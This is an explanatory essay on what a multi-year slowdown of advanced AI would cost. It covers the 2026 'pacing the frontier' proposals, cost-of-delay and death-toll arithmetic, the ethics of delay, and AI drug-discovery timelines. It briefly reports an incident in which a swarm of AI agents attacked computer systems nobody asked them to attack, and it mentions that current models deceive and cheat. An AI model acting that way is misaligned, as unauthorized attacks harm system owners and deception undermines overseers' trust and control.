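# What a multi-year slowdown of advanced AI would cost

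## What a slowdown postpones and how its cost is counted

A slowdown of AI is a deliberate reduction in how fast the most capable AI systems improve. People who favour one mostly want to lower the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, before anyone knows how to control it. But advanced AI may also bring cures, higher incomes and scientific discoveries. A slowdown would delay these benefits, and some people would die in the meantime. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much would be lost, and how far a slowdown would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to justify that loss. The question became practical in 2026 because the heads of leading AI companies began to propose slowing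 down.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The frontier consists of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the signatories use "pacing" to mean deliberately controlling the speed of progress. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, so that society has "the option to buy time". It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the first wave of signatures; the number later reached 1,386 and included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One signatory, Dean Ball, is quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* as saying that most signatories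 he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and another signatory, called for an actual slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could have done catastrophic damage. His central claim about time is that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers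 spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Amodei gives no probability for this claim, which makes it hard to weigh against anything else.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, the most concrete of the five, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) connects the difference with pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage of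 training, for its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's leaders published a parallel essay the same day, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies acknowledge the competitive disadvantage of slowing. Karpf (2026) is less trusting of Amodei, and points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when the first essay appeared.

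These proposals differ greatly in strength. A short wait between models lets development continue but delays using each new model to build its successor by weeks or months. A slowdown of several years holds back the whole frontier, so capabilities still rise but reach any given level years later. A halt stops the development of more capable models, at least until researchers can show that the next step is safe.

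Amodei rejects the halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that people can build AI safely. Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop the car and Amodei proposes to ease off a little (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI development, Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible as a step towards an international deal (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

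The length of a measure is also a poor guide to its calendar delay, the number of years by which it postpones a given level of capability. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the six-week postponement "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be right about the commercial sacrifice, but Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay. If Anthropic applies the 14-day wait to every model, the median delay is about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. For the 60-to-90-day wait, the medians are about two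 months and three and a half to five months, respectively, with wide uncertainty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stricter rule, under which companies doing AI research could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A calendar delay of several years would take much stronger measures than Anthropic has adopted.

### The gap between two paths

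The cost of delay is the gap between two paths: the benefits that people receive each year without the slowdown, minus the benefits they receive with it, summed over time. If $B(t)$ stands for the benefits in year $t$ at full speed and $B_s(t)$ for the benefits with the slowdown, then

$$C=\sum_t \left[B(t)-B_s(t)\right].$$

For concreteness, suppose that AI adds $1,000 to the average person's income in its first year, $2,000 in its second, and so on until the gain levels off at $5,000. The slowdown moves this whole path back by two years. (These numbers, like the others in the worked examples below, are illustrations and not estimates.)

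| Year | Gain at full speed | Gain with slowdown | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 3 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 6 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 7 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

The gaps add up to $10,000 per person, equal to two years of the full gain. The first two years, when the slower path yields nothing, account for only $3,000. The rest builds up afterwards, because later gains also arrive late until the slower path catches up. So the cost depends heavily on how large AI's benefits eventually become, and the gap stays open if they never level off.

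This sum should use the benefit delay, the number of years by which people receive AI's benefits later. It can be shorter or longer than the calendar delay, because a new drug, for example, also needs trials, factories and doctors. The table also assumes that both paths end at the same level and that neither ends in catastrophe, so it shows only the costs of a slowdown.

Adding up gaps treats all losses alike, but some are temporary and others are permanent. If mathematicians get a theorem in 2032 instead of 2030, they still get the same theorem. If an economy reaches some level of income two years late, people miss two years of the extra income and then have it. But someone who dies before a cure arrives never benefits from it. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei mentions this as a reason to feel the urgency of AI's benefits. Death also turns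 the other delayed benefits into permanent losses, since a person of 85 may not live to see a richer economy that arrives two years late. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, tend to put these permanent losses first, often as a number of deaths per day or per year of delay. An existential catastrophe would also be a permanent loss, and for everybody at once, so neither side can claim that only the losses it warns about are irreversible.

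### The units of account

Analysts compare such losses using measures from medicine and economics. One is the mortality hazard, the probability that a living person dies within a year. In a town of 10,000 people where the hazard averages 1 percent, about 100 residents die each year. If medicine developed with AI would halve the hazard, each year that medicine is delayed would result in about 50 additional deaths.

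Those 50 people may have had very different amounts of life ahead of them. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life weighted by how good the person's health or life is. Ten years in a condition rated 0.5 make five QALYs. If the 50 are mostly old and ill and the new medicine would have given each of them five QALYs, the year of delay loses 250 QALYs, the same number lost when five young adults die with 50 healthy years ahead of each.

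A different conversion expresses deaths in money, so that they can be compared with income. It uses the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money people would trade for a small change in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. It is not a price anyone has put on their own life. If each of the 10,000 residents would pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the town would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that value, the 50 lives count as $500 million.

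The estimated cost of a slowdown also depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less than earlier ones. At 3 percent, $100 a year from now is worth about $97 today, and $100 ten years from now about $74. Without discounting, a one-off benefit that comes a year late loses no value, as long as the same people are there to enjoy it. Discounting also gives less weight to the far future, which weakens both the argument for a slowdown, based on the centuries that a catastrophe would erase, and the argument against it, based on the very long lives that AI might make possible.

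The last of these adjustments is for diminishing marginal utility, which means that each additional unit of income or life adds less well-being than the one before. Under a common assumption called logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. An extra $10,000 then does as much for a person who earns $10,000 as an extra $80,000 does for a person who earns $80,000. For people who are already comfortable, even enormous growth may be a modest gain to weigh against the risk of losing everything. The economist Charles Jones built a growth model around this trade-off. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), explosive growth outweighs the existential risk in his model only if utility is nearly logarithmic or people expect large gains in life expectancy.

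None of these measures settles whose losses count. The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts the lives of people whose existence depends on our choice. If a catastrophe kills the whole town, the loss on the first view is roughly 10,000 people. The second view adds everyone who would otherwise have been born there, say 90,000 people over the following centuries. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

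### How much safety a year must buy

The two sides meet in a single comparison: what a year of delay costs, against the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the year buys. Write $C$ for the cost of one year of delay and $V$ for what a catastrophe would destroy, in the same unit. The delay is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe falls by more than

$$\Delta p^{*}=\frac{C}{V}.$$

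This threshold is the break-even risk reduction. In the town, a year of delay results in 50 deaths and a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, so the year must lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.5 percentage points. On the impersonal view, with 100,000 lives at stake, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points would be enough.

The choice of unit matters almost as much. Suppose the average resident has 40 QALYs left. Then the year of delay loses 250 QALYs out of 400,000, and the threshold drops to about 0.06 points even on the person-affecting view, because the 50 people whom the delay kills had little time left. But if AI medicine would give old and young the same very long life, those 50 lose as much as anyone else would, and the threshold returns to 0.5 points.

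Waiting also exposes people to background risk, the chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI. The calculation already includes the town's ordinary deaths. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that advanced AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war that destroys the town, the slowdown must reduce the risk from AI by about 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.5.

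A slowdown that does not improve safety has only costs, whatever the moral view. This was Amodei's objection to slowing down in 2023, when proposals for a pause first drew wide attention. Amodei writes that it was unclear then what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently as agents, or deceive or cheat to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, and researchers can learn from it. On this argument, a year's delay may have been worthwhile in 2026 but not in 2023, because researchers can now use the time to make more progress on safety.

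*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026) presents a formal model that partly contradicts this. In its benchmark scenario, earlier months of pause are worth more than later ones. A month's pause at the start of the takeoff, the period of rapid AI progress that the model covers, removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe. That multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.12. The value then declines, and from about month 16 a pause does net harm, because the existing AI system is already dangerous, a pause means living with it for longer, and little future risk remains for new safety knowledge to reduce. But the model allows for an exception close to Amodei's point. If stronger AI systems make safety research productive enough, a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that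 depends on how fast safety research improves as AI systems do.

The benefit of a pause also depends on what developers do during it. In this model, if they move their research computing power into safety work, they learn 2.16 times as fast as usual, and the first month removes 0.255 of cumulative hazard, more than twice as much as it otherwise would. If they use all of that computing power to run existing models for customers, they learn at half the usual speed, and the pause stops being worthwhile more than a month sooner.

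People who want to slow down disagree about how much a real year of slowdown would reduce the risk. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are not a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Lifland could be right about that, and Amodei could still be right about the first extra year or two. Two years that cut the probability of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent would clear the town's threshold ten times over, but the remaining risk would not be very small. Whether a third or a fifth year is worth the delay depends on how much further that year would reduce the risk.

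## The argument from deaths per year

The best-known way to estimate the harm from delaying advanced AI is to count the people who die during the delay. Roughly 60 million people die every year, so if advanced AI would have saved them all, a one-year slowdown would result in 60 million preventable deaths. The death count is sound, but using it to estimate the harm of a slowdown requires several further assumptions. Under fairly cautious ones, the toll falls to about a seventh of that figure, which is still millions of people.

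### From a manifesto to a death toll

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants technology to advance as fast as possible, makes the argument in its bluntest form in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and AI could achieve together, and he lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He writes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". In this passage he doesn't give a death toll or say when the cures would arrive.

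In *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), Axios judged that the manifesto's medical passage would have made a powerful case on its own, but that Andreessen spoiled it by listing "existential risk" and "risk management" among enemy ideas. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end.

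The journalist Kelsey Piper took the same thought seriously in a 2023 essay but reached the opposite conclusion. About 150,000 people die each day, she writes, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI that could do their work might add hundreds of millions more, all better than the best humans. So someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should think there is a good chance of having one within years of such AI arriving. Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted to slow AI down because a catastrophe would leave nobody to recover from it.

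Bostrom uses a newer figure, 170,000 deaths a day. He replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He uses the figure to describe a world that gives up superintelligence altogether, not to estimate how many deaths a day's delay would cause, though other people easily read it that way.

Piper's daily figure comes to 55 million deaths a year, and Bostrom's to 62 million. These totals are then multiplied by the length of the slowdown. The forum post *Guys I might be an e/acc* (short for effective accelerationist) assumes 60 million deaths a year, a ten-year pause and a world of 8 billion people. Its author guesses that the pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent. On these numbers, the pause leads to 600 million deaths from ordinary causes and avoids 400 million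 expected deaths from AI, a net increase of 200 million deaths.

This result holds only if AI ends all mortality as soon as it arrives, which the author concedes is a simplification. One commenter raised the case where AI only halves mortality. A ten-year pause would then lose about 300 million lives but save 400 million, so counting deaths alone favors the pause. The author ended up only very weakly against a pause, and less sure than before that anyone could know whether it would be better.

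Such death tolls appeal partly because they count people who are alive now. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* points out that when people decide about housing, surgery or war, almost nobody accepts devastating harm over the coming decades for the sake of benefits in the very distant future. That is a fair objection to arguments about the distant future, but it doesn't apply to the risk that AI kills everyone alive today, who are the same people the death toll counts.

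### Who dies, and of what

Recent estimates of how many people die each year agree closely. For 2023, WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) gives 61 million, and *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates*, part of the Global Burden of Disease project, gives 60.1 million (uncertainty range 59.0 to 61.1 million). Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023), a page they keep up to date, gives 63 million for 2025. *All countries*, a table from INED, the French institute for demographic studies, lists 8.30 billion people and 7.7 deaths per 1,000, which comes to about 64 million a year. These last two figures are UN projections. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) shows that the UN's estimates of past deaths stop at 2023, with the next update due in July 2027.

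So Bostrom's 170,000 a day is about right for the mid-2020s. Piper's 150,000 matches the 55 million deaths that Our World in Data's *Causes of death globally* gives for 2019, but is now a little low. Ritchie and Mathieu expect yearly deaths to keep rising as the world's population ages, so deaths during a ten-year delay would total more than ten times today's yearly number.

When each type of cancer is counted separately, heart disease kills the most people, followed by stroke, chronic lung disease and infections such as pneumonia. All cancers together caused 18 percent of deaths in 2019. *How Am I Going To Die?* (Chamie, 2026) attributes about three-quarters of all deaths to noncommunicable diseases and about 14 percent to infectious ones. The rest include injuries and deaths around birth. The mix varies greatly by region. In sub-Saharan Africa, the main causes of death include pneumonia,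 malaria, diarrhoea and HIV/AIDS.

Of the 60.1 million people who died in 2023, 4.67 million (about 8 percent) were children under five, and another 0.87 million were aged 5 to 14. People aged 80 or over accounted for 17 percent of deaths in 1995, and the United Nations expects them to account for more than half by the late 2050s. Most of the people who would die because of a slowdown would therefore be old, and how much life they would lose depends on what AI could do about old age itself.

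### Six assumptions

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. About 60 million people die each year.
2. Advanced AI could prevent nearly all of these deaths.
3. It would do so as soon as it arrived.
4. A slowdown of one year would delay this by one year.
5. AI would arrive safely with or without the slowdown.
6. Failing to prevent a death is morally like causing one.

The first five produce the toll, and the sixth turns the toll into an accusation.

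**Could AI prevent nearly all deaths?** Perhaps it could in the long run. Bostrom assumes that medicine developed by superintelligence would lower everyone's mortality hazard to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that would leave about 5.8 million deaths a year, roughly a tenth of today's number. Reaching that rate would require a cure for ageing. Curing the diseases on the WHO's list one at a time would do much less, because an 85-year-old whom a new drug saves from a heart attack still has an aged body and may soon die of a stroke. Amodei, who is very optimistic about medicine, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but even that would fall short of preventing nearly all deaths.

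Some deaths also have little to do with a lack of medical knowledge. Doctors can already prevent or treat malaria and most deadly diarrhoea cheaply, but people still die of them because they are poor or live far from a clinic. AI could help by making countries richer or care cheaper, but a scientific breakthrough alone would not help.

Preventing a death means postponing it, and the number of deaths per year doesn't measure by how long. Suppose AI's only medical benefit were one extra month of life for every dying person. Everyone who died during a year of delay would miss that month, and the death count would be 60 million, the same as if AI could have given them centuries.

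Deaths would not stop as soon as advanced AI arrived, because cures take time to reach patients, but this lag weakens the argument less than critics tend to think. If every cure takes ten years to get from the AI to patients, a one-year slowdown still delays each cure by a year, and a year's worth of patients still die. The lag changes which patients die and when, but it lowers their number only if it shortens enough to make up some of the delay, or if people find the cure by other means in the meantime.

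**Does a year's slowdown delay the cures by a year?** A one-year slowdown would probably delay treatments by less than a year if today's tools can find them, and by about a year if they need superhuman research. Researchers could still use existing models or build specialised ones during a slowdown of frontier models. The driverless cars that might prevent the car crashes Andreessen mentions don't require superintelligence either. But the huge research workforce that Piper imagines would consist of the general, very capable systems that a slowdown holds back.

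**Would AI arrive safely either way?** The case against slowing down depends most on the assumption that AI would be safe at either speed. People who die during a delay lose their chance at a cure only if AI developed at full speed would have saved them. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that people would die because of the wait if superintelligence were safe, but argues that superintelligence would kill the people it was supposed to save. The assumption is a problem even if that view is far too pessimistic. A slowdown is meant to make a safe arrival more likely, so anyone who assumes that AI will be equally safe at either speed has already assumed that the slowdown would not work.

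Andreessen and Piper hardly disagree about medicine. Piper accepts that AI could prevent most deaths and that some people would die because of a delay, but she favours delay because she thinks the danger is too great. Better mortality statistics won't settle whether the danger justifies a delay.

### A corrected death toll

A better estimate multiplies the yearly deaths by the share that AI would prevent, by the benefit delay and by the probability that AI goes well:

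$$D = M \times s \times b \times p$$

Here $M$ is the number of deaths per year, $s$ the share of them that AI would prevent, $b$ the benefit delay in years and $p$ the probability that AI developed at full speed does not end in catastrophe.

The share of deaths that advanced AI would prevent should exclude those that ordinary medical progress or existing AI models would prevent anyway, since both continue during a slowdown. It should also be the share that AI eventually reaches, not the share in its first year, because the losses, like those from delayed income, keep adding up until the slower path catches up.

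Take a two-year slowdown in a world where 62 million people die each year. The headline toll is 124 million. If AI would prevent 30 percent of deaths, it falls to 37 million. If only half of the calendar delay reaches patients, so that they get the cures one year late, it falls to under 19 million. With a 90 percent chance that AI goes well,

$$62\text{ million} \times 0.30 \times 1 \times 0.90 \approx 17\text{ million}.$$

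These inputs are illustrations, not forecasts. Cancer and infectious diseases together cause roughly 30 percent of deaths, so the example assumes that AI does about as much good as eliminating both. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Low value | Toll | High value | Toll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths per year | 60 million | 16 million | 64 million | 17 million |
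| Share that AI would prevent | 5% | 3 million | 90% | 50 million |
| Benefit delay | 0.2 years | 3 million | 2 years | 33 million |
| Probability that AI goes well | 50% | 9 million | 99% | 18 million |

The estimate is a product, so doubling any factor doubles the result, and the most uncertain factor matters most. That factor is the share of deaths that AI would prevent, followed closely by the benefit delay. The toll is about 100 million, close to the headline figure, if both take their high values, and under 600,000 if both take their low values. The yearly number of deaths gets nearly all the attention but adds little uncertainty, because people already know it to within a few percent.

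The probability that AI goes well has a modest effect on the number of deaths a slowdown would cause, but it matters far more to the number it could prevent. Seventeen million people are 0.2 percent of the world's population, so if we count only people alive today, the two-year slowdown saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. An accelerationist can reply that nobody has shown that a slowdown would lower the probability by even that much.

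The inputs also depend on each other. AI that could prevent 90 percent of deaths would have to understand and control human biology far better than people do. Such a system would be close to superintelligence, the kind of AI that people fear most. Someone who raises the share of deaths prevented from 30 to 90 percent should therefore reconsider the 90 percent chance of success, because AI powerful enough to end ageing would probably be more dangerous than a laboratory tool. Piper makes the related point that the hopes and the fears are both based on the assumption that AI will become able to do everything people can do and much more.

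Seventeen million deaths is still more than three and a half times the number of children under five who died in 2023. Even if AI would prevent only 5 percent of deaths, the two-year slowdown would result in nearly 3 million deaths, about four times the number of people who die by suicide in a year. Andreessen overstates his case, but on any of these assumptions he is right that a slowdown of several years would probably result in many deaths.

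The corrected toll, like the headline one, counts deaths rather than years of life. If the 17 million people would each have gained five years, the loss is about 84 million years of life. If they would each have gained fifty, it is about 840 million. Counting only deaths can also give absurd answers. A commenter on *Guys I might be an e/acc* imagined a ten-year pause that only postpones a certain extinction. By the post's method, this pause adds 600 million deaths and has no benefit, although 8 billion people get another ten years. Counting life-years, or QALYs, avoids this mistake.

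### Killing, letting die and forbidding a cure

Andreessen calls these deaths murder, which assumes that failing to prevent a death is morally like causing one. Even if that were true, the charge would fail, because a murderer ordinarily intends the victim to die. People who want to slow AI down do not want anyone to die of cancer, though they accept that some people will as a side effect of making everyone safer.

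Most people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. Killing is usually understood as starting the process that ends a person's life, and letting die as leaving alone a process that is already under way. A woman who poisons a stranger kills him, while one who buys a television with money that could have paid for his medicine lets him die. If there were no moral difference between the two, nearly everyone with money to spare would be as bad as someone who had killed many people. So would any AI company that uses its computers to generate advertisements instead of looking for new drugs, and any venture capitalist who invests in it.

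Critics question the distinction between killing and letting die. The patient dies either way, and some ways of letting people die, such as watching a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid getting wet, seem about as bad as killing them. So even if advocates of slowing AI killed nobody, they still have to explain why 17 million deaths are worth accepting.

A better accelerationist reply is that a government that forbids a cure does more than let people die. A bystander who stays on the sand while a swimmer drowns lets the swimmer die, but one who holds back a lifeguard on the way to help does something much closer to killing. A law that stops every company from building more capable models resembles holding back the lifeguard, whereas Anthropic postponing its own training run resembles a lifeguard setting off late. A factory owner who poisons a river does wrong even if nobody can name the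 people who will fall ill, so it makes little difference that the cures do not exist yet and that nobody can say whom they would have saved.

The danger to everyone else does make a difference. If the lifeguard can reach the water only by driving a truck across a crowded beach, a bystander may stop the truck even though the swimmer drowns. Governments already make a similar trade when they keep a new drug off the market until its makers have tested it, and some patients die waiting. The case for intervening is stronger with AI in that an untested drug mainly endangers the people who take it, while an AI catastrophe would kill people who never agreed to the risk. But it is also weaker, because a regulator can wait for the results of a drug trial, and nobody has an equally good way to measure how likely an AI catastrophe is.

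The distinction between killing and letting die also applies to AI companies. People who die in an AI catastrophe die because of something a company built, while people who die during a slowdown die of illnesses such as heart disease or cancer. If killing is worse than letting die, that gives a reason to count a death from AI as worse than a death from disease during a slowdown. This favours slowing down, unless the law that imposes the slowdown is itself close to killing. Someone who thinks killing and letting die are equally bad would give both deaths the same weight and would then have to compare how many people die in each case.

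## How quickly advanced AI could reduce deaths

The corrected death toll depends most on the share of deaths that advanced AI would prevent. Even if that share ends up large, it will start near zero and rise as treatments reach patients. A new treatment passes through many steps before it reduces deaths. So far, AI has shortened the early steps a good deal but hardly shortened the later ones, which take most of the time.

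### From an idea to an approved drug

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Researchers choose a target and then look for a molecule that blocks or activates it without doing too much harm elsewhere in the body. Both steps require searching a huge number of possibilities, which suits AI well. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, says in *AI Meets IPF* that it takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a candidate drug. The industry average is two and a half to four years. *AI in Drug Discovery* (Khairil, Koay and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, reports that AI shortens the early stages by roughly 30 to 70 percent.

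These numbers may overstate AI's contribution a little. One early showpiece was a set of molecules that an AI model designed to block an enzyme called DDR1. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* mentions complaints that the work relied heavily on what chemists already knew about the enzyme, and that the much-quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model. Even if Insilico's 13 months are right, the company saves between one and a half and three years on a process that, according to the trade publication PharmaVoice, can take up to 15 years.

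Researchers test a candidate drug in cells and animals before giving it to people. AI can predict which molecules are likely to be toxic, which avoids many wasted experiments. But it can't make a slow side effect appear sooner in a rat, and drugs that work in animals often fail in people.

The drug then goes through trials in people, normally in three phases. The figures below are from the FDA, the US drug regulator, as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

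| Phase | Participants | Main question | Typical length | Share of drugs that move on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

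Of 100 drugs that start phase 1, about 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3 and 6 or 7 pass it. Khairil and colleagues put the overall chance of approval slightly higher, at 8 to 12 percent. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, fewer than 5 percent of cancer drugs get through all three phases, which take 10.8 years on average.

Trials take years mainly because the outcomes that researchers want to measure take time to happen. Suppose they want to know whether a drug prevents deaths, and that they need about 100 deaths in the comparison group, the people who don't get the drug, before they can trust the result. The number of deaths to expect in that group is roughly

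$$d = n \times h \times T,$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the group, $h$ their mortality hazard and $T$ the length of the trial in years. If the disease kills 30 percent of patients a year, a group of 1,000 reaches 100 deaths in about four months. Among fairly healthy 60-year-olds with a hazard of 1 percent, the same group needs ten years. A trial of a treatment for ageing would look more like the second case. Researchers could finish it in one year with 10,000 people in the comparison group, so extra patients can replace time. But patients are scarce and trials are expensive, and no amount of intelligence makes the people in the comparison group fall ill sooner.

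Researchers can also measure something that changes earlier than survival does, such as lung capacity or tumour size. AI might find much better early signs, which could be one of its largest contributions to medicine. But somebody first has to show that an early sign predicts who lives longer, which means following patients for years at least once.

Regulators slow medicine down mostly through the trials they require, and their own review adds comparatively little time. The FDA accepted an application for the psoriasis drug zasocitinib in September 2026, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the decision date, about six months later. This is a priority review, which is faster than the standard kind. If AI allowed the FDA to decide overnight, patients would get the drug about half a year earlier.

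### From approval to fewer deaths

After approval, a company has to make the drug in quantity, and doctors, patients and whoever pays for the care have to adopt it. AI can plan a factory or a delivery route, but a construction crew still has to build the factory, at least until robots can. A therapy that technicians prepare separately for each patient, from the patient's own cells, is much harder to make and distribute than a pill, so equally impressive discoveries can save very different numbers of lives.

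COVID-19 vaccination shows how quickly an existing treatment can reduce deaths. Scientists designed the first vaccines within weeks of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and mass vaccination began that December, so testing and manufacture took up nearly all of the year. Watson and colleagues' *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) modelled the next twelve months in 185 countries and territories and estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths, or 14.4 million counting only deaths officially attributed to COVID-19. The higher estimate averages more than 1.6 million deaths prevented a month, so even a short delay would have led to many more deaths.

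These are model results, and they depend on what would have happened in a pandemic without vaccines, which nobody observed. The circumstances were also unusually favourable: governments paid for doses before the trials had ended, and so many people were catching the virus that the trials produced clear results within months. A drug for heart disease or dementia would have neither advantage. Even so, uptake was slow in poor countries. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines would have prevented 45 percent more deaths in low-income countries if each had vaccinated a fifth of its people by the end of 2021.

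### The record at the end of 2026

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026 (IntuitionLabs, *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals*, 2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a once-daily pill that blocks a protein called TYK2. Takeda tested it in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients (Chovatiya, *Q&A*, 2026). After 16 weeks, about 70 percent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. The drug works, but calling it an AI drug overstates AI's role. Another company had already won approval for a drug against the same target, and Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus's head of research rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug".

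Approving zasocitinib would also prevent very few deaths, since psoriasis rarely kills anyone. The drug's timetable is more useful here. Work on the target began around 2016, Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and the approval decision is due in 2027.

Rentosertib, from Insilico, has a better claim to the label and treats a far deadlier disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs scar and stiffen. AI identified both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from target discovery to a candidate ready for further testing. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, then reported an early phase 2 trial that randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing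 schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The average amount of air that patients could forcibly breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as safe and tolerable, with rare side effects that included liver problems and diarrhoea.

That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks of better breathing does not show that the drug extends life. The phase 3 trial gave its first patient the drug in September 2026. It will treat about 320 people for a year, and the main results are due around October 2029. According to PharmaVoice, patients with this disease typically live two to four years after diagnosis, so many people diagnosed today will die before anyone knows whether rentosertib works.

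Other candidates have failed. Sumitomo's DSP-1181 looked safe in phase 1, but development stopped there, and *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* cites it as a case where fast discovery did not lead to further progress. Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, also got no further than phase 1. The company Recursion set a public goal of having 100 drugs in clinical testing within its first ten years, but after about ten years it had four, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that Recursion later shelved three prospective drugs to cut costs. But most drugs fail however people find them, so these failures don't show that AI is bad at finding drugs.

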